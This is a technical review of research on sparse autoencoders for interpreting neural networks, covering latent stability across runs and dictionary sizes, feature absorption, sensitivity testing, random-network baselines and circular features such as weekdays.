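Two latents can write similar directions but fire on different inputs or with different strengths. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the consequences in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which convert images into vectors. For each sampled latent, Li ablated it, separately ablated its match from a run with another seed, and compared how the encoder's output changed. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the error is

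$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where both sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction but half the size would just pass.

| Encoder layer | Active latents per token | Pairs with encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
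| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 76 | 79% | 70% |

No pair passed when Li matched latents to those of an autoencoder with random decoder directions or shuffled the matches between trained latents. A pass is therefore good evidence that two runs found the same thing. Every pair that passed had both similarities above 0.7, but many pairs above that threshold failed, including 208 of the 512 at DINOv2's layer 6.

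A cutoff of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose, as a short calculation shows. Suppose two latents fire on the same tokens with the same strengths, and their decoder directions have similarity $c$. The squared difference between what they write, divided by the squared length of what the first one writes, is $2 - 2c$. This ratio is 0.6 at $c = 0.7$ and falls to 0.25 only when $c$ reaches 0.875. It measures the difference only at the layer where the ablation takes place, but the error at that layer correctly predicted the final outcome for about 99 percent of Li's pairs.

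If one run had split another run's latent into several, removing those latents together should have the same effect as removing the original. Li tested this with weighted combinations of latents, and very few of the earlier failures passed. Of the pairs with a weak match, at most 11 passed in any setting. Splitting therefore seems to explain little of the disagreement between these runs, which all had dictionaries of the same size. Li studied vision encoders with L1 autoencoders, so the pass rates may not carry over to the TopK dictionaries that researchers use for language models.

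### Moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary should contain something new, but it could either keep the old latents and add to them or describe the same information in another way. Bricken and colleagues saw one base64 latent split into three as the dictionary grew, which suggests the second.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied this with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic* (its units can't be broken down further).

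Leask and colleagues tested completeness by *stitching*, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Suppose a feature has strength 1. If the small dictionary has no latent for it, adding one that reconstructs it correctly reduces the squared error from 1 to 0. If the small dictionary already reconstructs the feature, the added latent raises the reconstructed strength to 2 and the error from 0 to 1. They call latents that improve the smaller dictionary *novel latents* and those that duplicate its contents *reconstruction latents*.

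Testing every combination would take too long, so they used decoder similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, adding a latent from the larger dictionary generally reduced the error if its closest match in the smaller one had a similarity below 0.7, so they classed these latents as novel. They swapped the others in groups, replacing latents in the smaller dictionary with similar ones from the larger. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they could move step by step from the dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, and both kinds of step improved reconstruction on average.

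Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When it fired, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. So the smaller dictionary had left out some of this information, rather than only describing it more coarsely.

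### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one and seemed to combine them. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the incentive for sparsity, which encourages merging features. For example, a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of colour and shape can describe a blue square with one active latent instead of two.

To look for such combinations, they trained a *meta-SAE*, a sparse autoencoder whose training data are the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. They trained 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, using about four meta-latents for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents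 for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

A language model that saw only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often not atomic, and that no single dictionary size gives a set of latents that is both complete and atomic. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

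The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones aren't atomic. The meta-latents explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the rest could include a part specific to Einstein. Related features may also have similar directions because they have similar effects, as Bricken and colleagues suggested for the base64 latents. A meta-SAE could then use a scientist meta-latent to describe Einstein even if the network stored Einstein as a separate unit.

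### Latents that persist and latents that return

Peng and colleagues give a more optimistic account of the same phenomena, based on the theorems in the previous section. If atomic features exist, larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. Dictionaries would then differ most in their rare features. Many latents in a small dictionary should also persist in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both texts, and large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and more specific versions of them.

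They tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Such models produce one vector for a whole text, mainly so that software can compare texts by meaning. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of the decoder directions in one model and 69 percent in the other had a match in every larger dictionary. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 60 and 66 percent. Across dictionaries trained on different collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia and one that excluded it, between 26 and 59 percent of the latents matched. Principal components matched at most 15 percent of the time and typically about 1 percent, so the similarity of the texts alone doesn't explain the agreement.

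The third prediction contradicts the usual account of splitting, in which a general latent disappears permanently. Peng and colleagues tested it with three hierarchies of known categories: cities, biological species and the first letters of words. On average, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered each level best. In some cases a general latent disappeared and then came back. The table shows the share of examples on which the latent for "begins with a" fired.

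| Latents in the dictionary | Begins with "ab" | Begins with "ap" | Begins with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain this with a family of three features, such as pet, dog and cat. A dictionary with one latent for the family uses it for a mixture of all three. With two latents, the best solution is one for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can represent each feature separately.

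But Peng and colleagues also raised the number of active latents per text, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they used the higher number in the smaller dictionaries too, the general latent no longer disappeared. They therefore suggest that splitting may result mainly from forcing the description to be too sparse, so dictionary size may have had little to do with the latent's return.

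Small dictionaries can be incomplete even though their latents persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues looked for each small dictionary's latents in the larger ones, while Leask and colleagues looked for the larger dictionary's latents in the smaller one. Even if all 4,096 latents in a small dictionary persisted, they would make up only 3 percent of a dictionary with 131,072.

The two groups disagree about which latents are more basic. Leask and colleagues describe large-dictionary latents as combinations of small-dictionary ones, and Peng and colleagues do the reverse. For example, Peng and colleagues describe a latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary, which responds to the word "transform", the *Transformers* films and electrical transformers, as a mixture of separate latents from the largest dictionary. Each group partly assumes its answer when it chooses which dictionary to use as the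 building blocks. The two studies also used different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test. Until someone runs that test, Peng and colleagues' results are encouraging for text embeddings but don't overturn the finding of low agreement in Llama 3 8B.

### The wrong number of active latents

A poorly chosen L0 can mix features even when the dictionary is the right size and the features don't overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an average L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each took on some of feature 0, even though training had started from the correct solution. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent when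 the others were present, their latents took on a negative amount of it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relate this to *feature hedging*, in which an autoencoder without enough resources to represent features separately uses the correlations between them to reduce its error. As a simplified example, suppose a latent represents feature 1, and no latent is available for feature 2, which has strength 1 whenever it is present. Feature 2 occurs on 60 percent of tokens with feature 1 and 20 percent of tokens without it. The shared bias can supply 0.2 of feature 2, the average for tokens without feature 1. On tokens with feature 1, the estimate with the least squared error is 0.6, so the latent adds the other 0.4. This lowers the average squared error on those tokens from 0.40 to 0.24.

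In general, the best extra amount is the difference between the two rates. It is positive for features that tend to occur together, negative for those that tend to exclude each other, and zero for independent ones. Negative mixing may be widespread in language models because many topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

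In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder restricted to 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same restriction. Comparing the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore have led to rejecting the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too low affected every latent. Setting it too high also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. Lowering L0 to the correct value during training fully repaired the damage from starting too high, but raising it did not fully repair the damage from starting too low.

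Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a language model's true L0 using the average absolute similarity between decoder directions, which should be lowest when latents share the fewest ingredients. In their synthetic data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way coincided with the best performance on classification tasks that use a few latents. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0.

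This makes the stability results harder to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share in TopK autoencoders rose from 50 to 62 percent as they reduced the number of active latents from 80 to 32. If the true number of active features is higher than 32, the more repeatable dictionary could also mix features more, because correlations in the data would tend to make every run learn the same mixtures.

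Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours are the most likely to reappear, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat high similarity between decoder directions as a sign of mixing. Peng and colleagues also suspect that clusters of related latents share a component that should be separate. Both views could be right, because one measurement compares latents within a dictionary and the other compares whole dictionaries. If so, the most repeatable latents would include mixtures that every run makes in the same way.

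## Does a convincing explanation show that a latent is a true feature?

Researchers usually judge a latent by its description. They read the text that activates it, or have a language model read it, and look for a phrase that fits, such as "words that start with S". Finding such a phrase doesn't establish that the network has a feature for that property. The latent may fail to activate on many words that start with S, in which case the phrase describes something other than what the latent detects. Equally clear descriptions might also fit latents from a network that has learned nothing, and then finding one would be weak evidence about what training produced.

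### Precision and sensitivity

The *precision* of a latent is the share of its activity that fits the description. Its *sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of fitting cases on which it fires. Suppose a text has 1,000 words that start with S. If a latent fires on 700 words and 630 of them start with S, its precision is 90 percent and its sensitivity is 63 percent. The F1 score combines the two as $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.63 / (0.9 + 0.63)$, or 0.74.

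We can judge a latent's precision by reading its examples, but not its sensitivity, because the examples include only texts on which the latent fired. Bricken and colleagues could check both for their Arabic latent because a simple program recognises Arabic script, but most properties have no such program.

Automated scores often have the same blind spot. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues use, a language model uses the latent's description to classify 100 passages, 50 that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share it classifies correctly. Suppose the described property occurs in one passage in 1,000 and the latent fails to activate on half of those. Only about one random passage in 2,000 is then a missed case, so a sample of 50 would include one in about one test in forty. A latent that misses half its cases would therefore score almost the same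 as one that misses none.

### Testing latents on newly written text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for missed cases by having a language model write new ones. For each latent, they

1. collect 15 short passages that activate it, including the 10 with the highest activations,
2. show these to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new passages of the same kind, and
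3. count the share of new passages on which the latent fires.

They leave out any written description of the latent. In early trials, adding one made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Their most detailed test used an autoencoder from Gemma Scope with about a million latents, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between the sensitivity and interpretability scores was only 0.24.

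The figures probably make the dictionary look better than it is. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents that Tian and colleagues sampled qualified for the test. The others fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, or stopped firing on too many of their examples when these were shortened. The test therefore favours common latents that need little context.

A latent might also get a low score because GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable passages. To check this, human annotators compared passages with a latent's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. Of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a latent, they judged 79 percent indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of the generated passages that had activated one. The sample is small, and at least one annotator was an author, but the result makes unsuitable passages an unlikely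 explanation for most of the failures.

Annotators can only compare what they notice, though. One of the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied responded to encoded text but not to other base64 data. Most readers would see no difference between the two kinds of string. So a latent that does not activate on a similar passage could be an unreliable detector of a broad property or a reliable detector of a narrower one. The description is wrong in both cases, but in the second the latent could still be a true feature.

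Latents in larger dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in smaller autoencoders of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Sensitivity was also lower when fewer latents were active per token. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues accounted for how often the latents fired.

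### The S-word that the S latent misses

Feature absorption would produce this pattern. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied it using the first letters of words, because a program can check the answer for every word. A language model receives a common word such as "short" as a single token, not as separate letters, so it has to learn which letter the word starts with. Gemma 2 2B can usually name the letter when the prompt includes a few examples.

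For each letter, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activation vectors at the word's token, then found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. In every Gemma Scope autoencoder, these latents had a lower average F1 score than the probes. When few latents were active per token, the letter latents tended to be precise but missed many words. When many were active, they caught more words but also fired on more wrong ones.

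In one autoencoder, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". The probe detects the S in "short", and the network can name the letter. Another latent, 1085, fires on variants of "short", including "SHORT".

Latent 1085 carries the missing information. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as the main latent usually is on other S-words, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

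Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with ablations. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. On "short", ablating latent 1085 changed this difference far more than ablating any other latent. They then removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the S probe and repeated the ablation, and the effect disappeared. So the network was naming the letter using the S component of the "short" latent, not the rest of what the latent represents.

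The description "starts with S" therefore names something the network really uses, but latent 6510 doesn't reliably show when it is present. Anyone who used the latent to detect S-words would miss "short", and the latent's own examples wouldn't reveal the gap. Switching the latent off would also leave the S information in "short" untouched. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off one letter's latent and activating another's. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others, as we would expect if other latents had absorbed the letter.

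Feature splitting is less of a problem than absorption, which leaves the main latent with exceptions that look arbitrary. For example, another Gemma Scope autoencoder splits the letter "l" between one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Each latent follows a simple rule, and together they cover both cases.

### Why sparsity training creates the gap

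The earlier example of code and Python showed that full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove that partial absorption lowers it too. Let $f_1$ be "starts with S" and $f_2$ be "short", with perpendicular directions and strength 1. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, define two latents:

| | Direction it detects | Direction it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
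| Latent 2 | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

With $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature. On an S-word other than "short", the activation vector is $f_1$, so latent 1 has activation 1 and latent 2 is silent, whatever $\delta$ is. On "short", the vector is $f_1 + f_2$. Latent 1 then has activation $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 has activation 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

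The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the activations sum to $2 - \delta$. Training can therefore move smoothly from the correct solution to full absorption, lowering the penalty at every step.

The proof allows latent 2's decoder direction to be longer than 1, which both 2023 papers rule out. The argument still works if we fix the length at 1. Latent 2 then needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ on "short", so the sum is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

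Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 still had exactly the right decoder direction, but it didn't activate when feature 1 was present. The decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 was a mixture of both features. The other two latents were still correct. Absorption therefore doesn't require superposition or a shortage of latents.

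Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another version, feature 1 occurred with feature 0 in 95 percent of cases and alone in the rest. When both were present, the latent for feature 0 had an activation of 0.67 instead of 1. BatchTopK autoencoders also showed absorption, although they have no L1 penalty. They limit the number of active latents, so representing two features with one latent leaves room for another latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

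### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues look for words whose first letter the probe identifies although every main latent for that letter is silent. They count such a word as absorbed if

- ablating one particular latent changes the logit difference by at least 1.0 more than ablating any other, and
- that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

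The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope and their own autoencoders, trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B with an L1 penalty or TopK. The rate varied widely between letters. It was higher in larger dictionaries and when fewer latents were active per token. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell under the same two conditions, so absorption is a plausible cause of that decline, although neither paper tests the connection directly.

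The absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out words for which several latents share the absorbed direction, and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating latents at the original word no longer affects the answer.

First letters may also be unusually prone to absorption. A large dictionary has many latents for single words, and each could absorb the feature for its word's first letter. We can't assume that absorption is as common for a property such as "legal text".

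Newer designs have not removed the problem. It occurs with JumpReLU in the Gemma Scope results and with TopK in the tests on Llama. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as the dictionary grows, even for Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to reduce absorption. Larger Matryoshka dictionaries therefore still have latents that are less reliable than their examples suggest. This doesn't show that the design fails to reduce absorption, because latents can miss cases for other reasons.

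### Descriptions from untrained networks

A latent that fires whenever its description holds might still reflect only the text and not anything the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer transformer, which kept the numbers in its weight matrices but removed the arrangement that training had produced. An autoencoder trained on the shuffled network's activations learned mostly latents that fired on a single token, along with others the researchers could not interpret.

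Latents for single tokens are easy to get from a network with random weights. Every occurrence of "Paris" starts with the same vector, and random layers can transform that vector without erasing the differences between tokens. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for "Paris" that has an accurate description, even though the network contains no learned information about the city.

Interpretability scores did distinguish the trained network from the shuffled one in that experiment, but the difference may not hold in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. It compares five versions of each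 model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised, including embeddings | All weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as in each trained matrix |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except those that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Noise control | The input vector, drawn afresh each time a token occurs; the weights are trained |

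To score an explanation, researchers marked tokens in passages of text and asked a language model which passages were marked correctly. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores across the layers. The noise control scored close to 0.5, which shows that not every explanation gets a high score. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, which is consistent with what Bricken and colleagues found in their small transformer. An untrained network can get a high score, but only if the same token always starts with the same vector.

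Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models in how many different tokens activated each latent. They measured this by the entropy of the latent's activity across tokens, which is zero if all the activity is on one token and about 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, average entropy increased in later layers, as we would expect if the latents there represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not increase in this way. The randomised models' latents were mostly simple, as in the shuffled transformer, but the average interpretability score did not reflect this because an accurate description of one token counts as much as an accurate description of a broad context.

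There is also a mathematical reason to expect some structure in a random network. If an input vector is a sum of feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_i a_i f_i = \sum_i a_i\,(W f_i)$$

The result has the same features with the same strengths, but along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in simulations that a random network's nonlinear layers can make its activations easier to describe sparsely. They did not determine which of these effects explains the results in transformers.

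The latents of a random network aren't necessarily false, because the network does represent which token it received, and a latent for "Paris" may describe that correctly. But a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, and other measures do show a difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a randomised GPT-2 than in the trained one. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess transcripts by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

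### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. If standard tests can tell whether an autoencoder has learned the model's features, they reasoned, a normal autoencoder should do much better than one that is prevented from learning them. They tested three restricted versions:

| Version | What they fixed | What training could still change |
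|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The random direction each latent writes | When each latent fires, and how strongly |
| Soft-frozen decoder | A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 between the direction each latent writes and its random start | The whole encoder, and the written direction by up to 37 degrees |
| Frozen encoder | The random direction each latent detects | The threshold for firing, and the direction each latent writes |

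Researchers tested the autoencoders in several ways. For probing, they chose the latent whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. They repeated this with five latents. For editing, they replaced some of the latent activations for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say people there speak French.

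The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an average of 160 latents active per token.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
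| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' summary, restricted autoencoders score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single restricted version achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which was much worse than the trained autoencoder at editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing.

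Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, so the directions tended to lie where the activations vary most. When they instead drew directions uniformly at random, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and probing accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67.

The restricted versions do not fully match the trained autoencoders. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they explained more variance in all 30. But many of the differences in probing and editing were small, even though the restricted versions had random directions in place of learned ones.

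### Are the latents or the tests at fault?

These results could mean that trained latents are little better than random ones, or that the tests can't detect how much better they are. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders.

Some of the results suggest a problem with the editing test in particular. Its score is the average of how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it preserves the others. An edit that does nothing never moves Paris to Japan but always leaves its language as French, so it should score about 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on the probing test, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. At that layer, the test could hardly have shown an advantage for the trained latents.

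The scores at layer 12 are well above 0.5, so this doesn't explain the success of the soft-frozen decoder there. But the editing test also trains a mask that selects which latents to transfer. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, it might combine many that are each only roughly right into a good edit. Probing has a similar problem. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in such a large dictionary, some latents will match a concept by chance.

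The choice of what to freeze also matters, because interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. If only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn, so a latent could come to detect a real property while writing an almost random direction. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for these two tests, and its results differ more from those of the trained autoencoder. Only about 30 percent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder's average score was 0.90. This suggests that the interpretability score depends on something the encoder learns, though it doesn't show whether the decoder directions are right.

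A test that both kinds of autoencoder pass provides only weak evidence for either. Suppose 90 percent of the latents in a trained dictionary have a good description, compared with 80 percent in a control. If a dictionary were equally likely to be either kind, finding a good description for one of its latents would raise the odds that it is the trained one to only 9 to 8.

The soft-frozen decoder may also have learned more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ has the form

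$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction perpendicular to $r$ that training can choose freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, so $u$ can point nearly straight at one. The latent would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. If two such latents fired together with equal strength, their random parts would partly average out, and their sum would have a similarity of about 0.73.

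Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has a negligible chance of being close enough to a given feature for a soft-frozen latent to point exactly along it. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6. Their tests with tighter limits answer this objection better. When a latent must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its random start, it can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Most of the probing and editing performance therefore doesn't depend on the decoder directions moving far, although the encoder could still learn freely in all these versions.

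Ordinary autoencoders may not move their decoder directions far either, at least early on. After 5 percent of its training, a JumpReLU autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. Most of its decoder directions were still close to their random initial values at that point. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders reduce most of the error by making small adjustments to random directions, without discovering new ones. This would help explain why runs with different seeds can learn such different latents.

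However, it can't explain the latents that recur. Suppose latents in two runs start in unrelated random directions and both move towards the same feature, but only as far as the soft-frozen limit allows. Their final directions would have a cosine similarity of about $0.6 \times 0.6$, or 0.36. The studies of repeated runs generally required at least 0.7, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half the latents in a GPT-2 dictionary recurred in nearly every run. Those latents must have moved much further from their random starts, towards directions that the data and the training objective determine.

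## Must a feature be a single direction?

A standard sparse autoencoder can represent features only as fixed directions, each with a strength of zero or more. The network may instead store a property on a shape such as a plane, a circle or a winding curve, where a point's position gives the property's value. Researchers call such a curve or surface a *feature manifold*.

### A circle described by eight latents

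Suppose a network stores the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, with midnight opposite noon. An autoencoder has eight latents spaced 45 degrees apart around the circle, with one at noon, the next at 3 p.m., and so on. If only one latent may fire, the best reconstruction of a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest latent has strength $\cos\varphi$ and squared error $\sin^2\varphi$. The error is largest halfway between two latents, where $\varphi$ is 22.5 degrees and the error is about 15 percent of the vector's squared length. The average error over the circle is about 5 percent, so the autoencoder explains 95 percent of the variance.

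Each latent would also have an accurate description, such as "between 10:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m.", and would fire whenever that description held. But the network would not use any of them as its unit. Only the angles between the latents' directions capture the fact that 3 p.m. comes after noon. The network could move any time forward by three hours with one rotation of the plane, while a description in terms of latents would need eight rules.

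If two latents may fire, the error disappears. A point halfway between two neighbours needs an activation of 0.54 from each. Three latents 120 degrees apart would be enough for exact reconstruction, but training has a reason to use more:

| Evenly spaced latents | Squared error halfway, one active | Sum of activations halfway, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
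| 32 | 0.01 | 1.005 |

The values in both columns keep improving as the number of latents grows, whether training limits the number of active latents or penalises their total activation. This could be how continuous families cause the endless splitting that Bricken and colleagues considered possible. The improvement also fits Dorrell's result on wide dictionaries, since every point on a circle lies on a different ray from the centre and could have its own latent.

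### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for multi-dimensional features in real models. To distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that share a plane, they call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift separates it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds with a direction for each breed. A continuous circle is irreducible because, however we rotate it, fixing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one.

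Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The *separability index* is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other, across all rotations. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points within a thin band around a line. A good candidate has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates for multi-dimensional features. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many latents, so neighbouring latents should have similar directions. They therefore grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Each group formed a circle with its items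 in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days of the week and months.

A circle can exist without helping the model do arithmetic. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did much better on months. To test whether these two models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the weekdays lie on a circle and moved the point for one day to the position of another. They replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average across prompts, so that information outside the plane could not cause a change in the answer. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation vector from a prompt about the other day.

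Moving the point within the plane found by grouping latents also shifted Mistral towards the new answer. At layer 8, the average logit difference between the old answer and the new one was −2.01, where negative values favour the new answer, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the weekdays. When the researchers used both planes unchanged at layer 6, the plane from the latents still gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. The group of latents therefore captured something the network uses, even if no single latent was the whole unit.

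### Seven points or a continuous ring?

These interventions replace one weekday's position with another's, so they would succeed whether the network uses the whole ring or only seven points on it. The mixture index hardly distinguishes the two cases either. With the band that Engels and colleagues used, an evenly filled circle would score about 0.22, and seven equally common points would score 0.29.

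Engels and colleagues looked for intermediate values by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activation vectors moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts but interpreted them differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

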